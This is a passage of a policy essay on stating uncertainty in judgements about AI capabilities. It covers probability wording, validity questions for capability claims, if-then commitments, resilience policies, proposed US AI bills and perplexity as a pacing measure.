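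The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates its confidence in a finding by how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. This suits AI because an official needs to know whether low confidence reflects a lack of tests or a dispute about what the tests mean. But the panel usually gives a likelihood only for findings in which it has high confidence. If AI analysts did the same, they would leave out most of their probabilities, and readers would supply their own. It seems better to give a probability and say that confidence in it is low.

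### What readers make of the words

Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers use it. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from the climate panel's reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. People read the terms as less extreme than the panel intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers beside the words. A table of definitions at the front of a document helps less, since many readers will never look at it.

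Wording also affects what people do. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999) asked students whether a friend with migraines should try a costly treatment. When doctors thought there was "some possibility" that it would help, about nine in ten students recommended it. When doctors thought this was "quite uncertain", only about a third did. Yet people take both phrases to mean a probability of roughly 30 to 35%, and when students saw that figure instead, a little over half recommended the treatment. Readers may therefore respond differently when an analyst writes that AI is "unlikely" to do something than when the analyst writes that there is "some possibility" that it will, even if both mean 30%.

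The worry that numerical probabilities create false precision has some support. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) ran experiments with national security professionals and found that people who had to estimate probabilities as numbers became more overconfident. But those who received numerical estimates from others became more cautious about risky action and more willing to gather information. In a separate study of almost 900,000 geopolitical forecasts, Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasts to a seven-step scale made them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Rounding may lose less information in forecasts about AI, so a range such as 25 to 35% is a sensible compromise.

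Narayanan and Kapoor go further in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no real foundation because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. These are good reasons to distrust a figure for human extinction, but weaker reasons to distrust a forecast that some system will pass a named test by June, because analysts can study earlier systems' results and will soon find out whether they were right.

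Officials may also disregard numerical estimates. In 2011 analysts gave President Obama estimates from about 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan. Obama treated the odds as even and later complained that the figures had disguised uncertainty. An analyst in that position should first ask whether the decision would be different at 40% than at 95%. The disagreement matters only if it would, in which case the official needs to know why the analysts differ.

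### Two official documents about AI

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the international AI summit in November 2023, handled limitations better than most official documents. It said that the abilities of leading models "may be greater than we have been able to assess", and listed cheap ways to get more out of an existing model, such as having several systems work together. It also described what might remove each main limitation. For example, models lost track of long tasks, but extra memory might help, as might software that let them detect their own mistakes.

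The paper also described the disagreement openly. Some experts thought the limitations would be permanent for certain uses, but progress had greatly exceeded expert predictions in many fields and fallen short of them in others. A minister who read this would have had little excuse for assuming that a weakness in 2023 would last.

The paper's weakness is that readers can't tell how likely any of this was, or how soon it might happen. It says rapid progress was "likely" to continue for several years without defining "likely", and that "today's AI agents currently struggle to perform most tasks" without naming a test. The online version is marked "Updated 28 April 2025" at the top, so a reader that spring could reasonably have taken "today" to mean 2025. A single date at the top of a document isn't enough if its claims date from different times.

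The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, last updated in February 2026, gives a clear date for its evidence. It describes several paths that AI might take by 2030, from a slowdown to much faster progress, but doesn't give their probabilities, which is understandable because it has to represent experts from many countries. Officials therefore get a good list of things to prepare for but little help in deciding which to fund first.

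Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they have good evidence may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if they wait, the danger may arrive before they are ready. The dilemma is hard to escape because AI changes faster than researchers can study it, though it is less severe for some measures than for others.

### Does the test match the claim?

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief for policymakers, proposes three questions about any statement of what AI can do: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and does the test support the claim? The brief is mainly about companies that exaggerate. Its main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who have or are studying for doctorates answer about 65% of them correctly.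 A high score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions. It gives less support to claims about other sciences or open-ended questions, and very little to claims about reasoning in general.

The same questions apply to claims about what AI cannot do. When researchers published GPQA in November 2023, their best system based on GPT-4 scored 39%. It was true that this system did worse than the experts, but it would have been risky to conclude that language models couldn't answer graduate-level science questions. Within a year, as Karnofsky notes, OpenAI's o1 had clearly beaten the experts' score. The 39% was also no evidence that AI couldn't contribute to scientific research, since a system can be useful in a laboratory without passing an exam in three subjects.

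Salaudeen and colleagues break the third question into five kinds of validity. Each needs a slightly different question when the claim is negative.

| Kind of validity | Question about "AI can" | Question about "AI cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Did the test cover all the important parts of the task? | Could someone do the task without the part that the system failed? |
| Criterion | Do those who pass also do well on an established measure of the task? | Do those who fail also do badly on it? |
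| Construct | Could the system have passed by a shortcut? | Could it have failed because of a refusal, a time limit or the format? |
| External | Would it succeed outside the test? | Would it still fail with better tools or more tries? |
| Consequential | Who might suffer if people trust the system too much? | Who might drop a safeguard they need? |

The brief recommends that developers of AI for critical uses, such as health care, state which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone uses the system. Regulators could ask the same of a developer who says a model is too weak to be dangerous.

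### A flat sentence, rewritten

Suppose a draft cyber strategy contains the sentence "AI cannot run an attack without expert help." The reader can't tell whether it describes what AI systems are able to do or what criminals are doing with them. The difference matters in December 2026 because AI models have run an attack without expert help in a test, but there is no confirmed public case of a criminal using one to do this against a well-defended company.

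The analysts might replace the sentence with the passage below. Its facts are real, but its probabilities are invented for the example.

> In tests reported by 1 December 2026, two AI models broke into a simulated company network that nobody was defending, without human help. We know of no confirmed case in which a hostile actor has used AI in this way against a real company whose security staff were monitoring its network. There is a realistic possibility (40 to 50%) that this will happen somewhere in the world by 30 June 2027. We count a case if a person chooses the target and starts the system but gives it no technical help, and the system gains control of the company's user accounts. The attacker may use any model, tools and number of tries. Our confidence in this estimate is low because no published test has included active defenders and because attackers hide their methods. We would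 raise the estimate if a model succeeded against active defenders in a test, or if a model that anyone can download broke into the simulated network. We would lower it if defenders reliably stopped the best models in several realistic tests. This judgement expires on 31 March 2027, or as soon as any of these results occurs, and should not be cited as current after that.

The passage states the task, systems, conditions and dates, and rules nothing out. The rest of the strategy has to be consistent with it, so the analysts can't later write that criminals "will need" skilled people.

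The analysts will find it hard to score this forecast, because an attack might happen without anyone finding out. If the chance of an attack is 45%, and the chance that investigators would publicly confirm it by the deadline is two in three, the chance of a confirmed case is 30% (0.45 × 2/3). The analysts could publish both figures and use the second to check their record. A company planning its defences needs the first, though the chance that any one company will be the victim is far lower.

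The full statement is longer than the eight words it replaces, and someone will shorten it for ministers, so the analysts should write the short version themselves: "By mid-2027 there is a realistic possibility (40 to 50%) that criminals will break into a well-defended company using AI and no experts." This leaves out the confidence level and the signs but keeps the event, the date and the probability, which makes it hard for anyone who cuts it further to turn it back into "cannot".

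### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter (2025), policy director at METR, says that people who think dangerous AI is far away or imaginary shouldn't mind such a promise, because if they are right it will never require anything. Those who expect dangerous AI soon would have a plan for it. The two sides can agree on what to do if the danger arrives without agreeing on a forecast.

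The companies' safety frameworks are the main example. A company might promise that if its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will protect the model from theft and make sure the model refuses such requests. If the company weren't ready to do this, it would stop developing more capable models until it was. By early 2025 up to 20 companies had signed a commitment to publish such frameworks. Painter has seen the promises lead companies to hire more people for security and safety, because managers realise that a lack of safeguards could one day delay a product.

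The promise still depends on someone noticing when the "if" has come true. Companies run most of the tests themselves, and Painter worries that they will publish long evaluations that no outside expert reads closely. He also thinks the tests are becoming harder to build. METR designed a set of AI research tasks to take experts eight hours, and the models of the time already did about as well as people in their first two hours. If nobody can make a test that a model fails, a company needs another trigger, such as how much of its own research it has handed over to AI, or a report of a real incident.

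Security is also expensive for small companies. One person told Painter that a leading developer with 30 staff might have to stop all its research to put the required protections in place. And a company that sees a rival cross a red line will be tempted to cross it too. METR originally proposed that a company in this position could continue, but should tell the government and the public that the risk was unacceptably high and that it was continuing anyway. Painter thinks such pressure is quite likely. Anthropic had committed to stop even if its competitors didn't, but has since dropped that commitment.

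Governments can also make if-then commitments, provided the trigger leaves enough time to act. Suppose a health service promises to separate its hospitals' computer networks once a model can break into a well-protected test network, and the work takes nine months. That trigger has arguably been met. On 1 December the British cyber authority expected models that anyone can download to reach a comparable level during 2027, which could be one to thirteen months later. If the hospitals started work that day, they might finish in time or be up to eight months late. A safer plan would use an earlier trigger, such as success on an easier network, or do the slowest parts of the work now.

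### Measures that pay off either way

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that need no trigger. They recommend resilience, meaning action taken before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. Their examples include early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and safety researchers, more technical expertise in government, and help for people who defend computer networks. They call most of these "no regret" policies, because they expect them to help however AI develops.

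Under the decision rule for protective measures, the hospitals that could spend £10 million to avert £200 million of damage from an automated attack had a threshold of a 5% chance of an attack. But separate networks also limit the damage from ordinary criminals. If that benefit alone is worth £6 million, the AI threat has to justify only the remaining £4 million, and the threshold falls to 2%. If it is worth more than £10 million, the hospitals should buy the protection even if they believe that AI will never attack anyone, so they don't need to settle the dispute about what AI can do.

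Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), contrast this with restrictions on which models companies may release. They think such restrictions can gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones. They point out that for years software has found flaws faster than people can. Its makers gave it away, and it became a standard tool for defenders. For biology, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also hinder a terrorist who had never used AI.

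Their argument is convincing for basic protections that hospitals and power companies should already have. It is less convincing as a reason to stop assessing AI's abilities, because some defences work only if people know what they are defending against. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. No one knew that the software needed fixing until someone tested what AI could do. The companies then improved it, and it caught nearly all of the designs most likely to work.

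Restricting a powerful model for a few months may itself make society more resilient, because software makers who get early access can repair flaws before attackers find them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short delays for testing can help defenders, but they object to controls that governments would have to keep tightening.

Some resilience measures are safe in some scenarios but not in others. Narayanan and Kapoor put open release of models in a separate category because it would spread defensive tools but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course would be difficult after millions of people had downloaded a model.

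They also argue that governments have invested so little in resilience, despite its usefulness, because it requires many agencies, legislators and companies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. A policy that doesn't depend on a forecast may therefore still depend on a government's ability to secure that cooperation.

### Review dates and the bills in Congress

An expiry date is useful only if somebody has to produce a new judgement when the old one lapses. Karnofsky gives an example of how quickly a new one can become necessary. According to Stanford's 2024 AI Index Report, no model could solve more than 5% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench test. About a year later, the best score was 22% on the same test and just over half on a smaller set of better-quality problems.

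Officials can choose how often to review a judgement by deciding how far out of date they will let it become. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, and officials don't want to be wrong by more than a factor of two, they should review their judgements about three times a year. The British cyber assessments came 16 and 18 months apart. Full reassessments every few months would be too much work for a small team, but most reviews could be brief. An analyst could check the published list of signs and extend the judgement if none had appeared.

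Delay is also the main weakness of the bills now before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal safety standards |
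| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

These bills would base policy on repeated tests rather than on one forecast of what AI will be able to do. The original FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, already included independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

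The proposals differ in what would happen after an inconclusive test. If a company needs approval before releasing a model, as under the MONITOR Act, doubt about what the model can do will tend to delay its release. If the company may release the model unless an official blocks it, the model will tend to be released despite that doubt. Legislators have to choose between these defaults even if they can't agree on how capable AI will become.

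Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in that time. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold. Capability thresholds fixed when a bill passed would probably be out of date by the time they applied, so it is better to let the regulator set and revise them.

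The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or what goes into building them. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. To enforce a limit on capability growth, though, the regulator would need a way to measure it.

### Perplexity as a common measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the pieces that came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. For example, a model that gave probabilities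 of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three pieces that came next would have a perplexity of 4, meaning that on average it was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands. He suggested that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This is an if-then commitment triggered by a number. It also doesn't require agreement on whether a model "understands", since anyone with access to the model and the test passages could calculate its perplexity.

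On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But developers measure loss after the first stage of training, when the model has learned only to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code, and the earlier loss measurement does not capture anything the model gains in this second stage.

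Models with similar loss can differ a lot in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss, GPT-4o and o3. On a scale of general capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

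Companies could cheat as well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any Z in the test, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler ones might be harder to find. Companies could also discover better training methods and hold them back, then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted or somebody broke it. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a larger system, since a temporary slowdown would give people time to prepare.

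Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considers perplexity a good candidate for such a measure, and quotes a member of METR who prefers it to counting the computing power used in training. Better methods let companies train more capable models with the same computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models every year. The European Union's threshold for the most capable models has this problem.

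Perplexity can't replace a statement about a particular task, because nobody can work out from a score of 4 or 3.5 whether a model could break into a hospital. It would be more useful as a signal to test again. A government could decide that its published judgements expire, and order new tests, whenever a new model's perplexity falls by a set amount. The o3 example shows that it would need a second signal for improvements from later training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) suggests other possible signals, including how much of a company's AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee its AI agents.

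### How much evidence should a rule require?

Even with good measures, people disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts anyone. Karnofsky argues that by the time researchers understand a risk from AI rigorously, it may already be too high. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that tobacco and oil companies spent years calling for more research to delay regulation, and that AI companies control much of the evidence about their own products. The paper recommends rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document tests and report incidents.

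Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about the opposite error. They hold that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their 2026 essay sets a higher bar for measures that respond to harm nobody has yet seen, fall on people who didn't cause the harm, or bypass the normal process of making law. They recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have banned sharing any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version. The government also restricted encryption software that later made online banking possible, until court rulings and policy changes lifted the restrictions.

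The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that governments can label some risks "speculative" and give them lower priority, or delay preparing for dangers that aren't immediate. This objection has some merit, because tests may provide good evidence for a danger that nobody has yet observed, such as an automated attack on a well-defended company.

Casper and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree less than their language suggests. Both groups want governments to collect better evidence, for example through incident reports. They can agree on this because a reporting duty imposes little burden and is easy to repeal, so it takes little evidence to justify. A ban on releasing a model is far more burdensome and should require far more evidence, unless the possible harm is very large and irreversible.

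Precautionary restrictions can also last indefinitely, because no test can prove that a model will never cause harm. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably ask people who favour strong controls to specify where they would stop. A restriction should therefore have an expiry date too, along with a description of the evidence that would justify lifting it sooner. If the government can't describe any such evidence, it is no longer basing the restriction on what AI can do. But if a restriction lapses automatically while tests still show a serious danger, companies will have a reason to stall until the deadline. Legislators should instead require a fresh decision on that date and make companies give evaluators the access they need to inform it.
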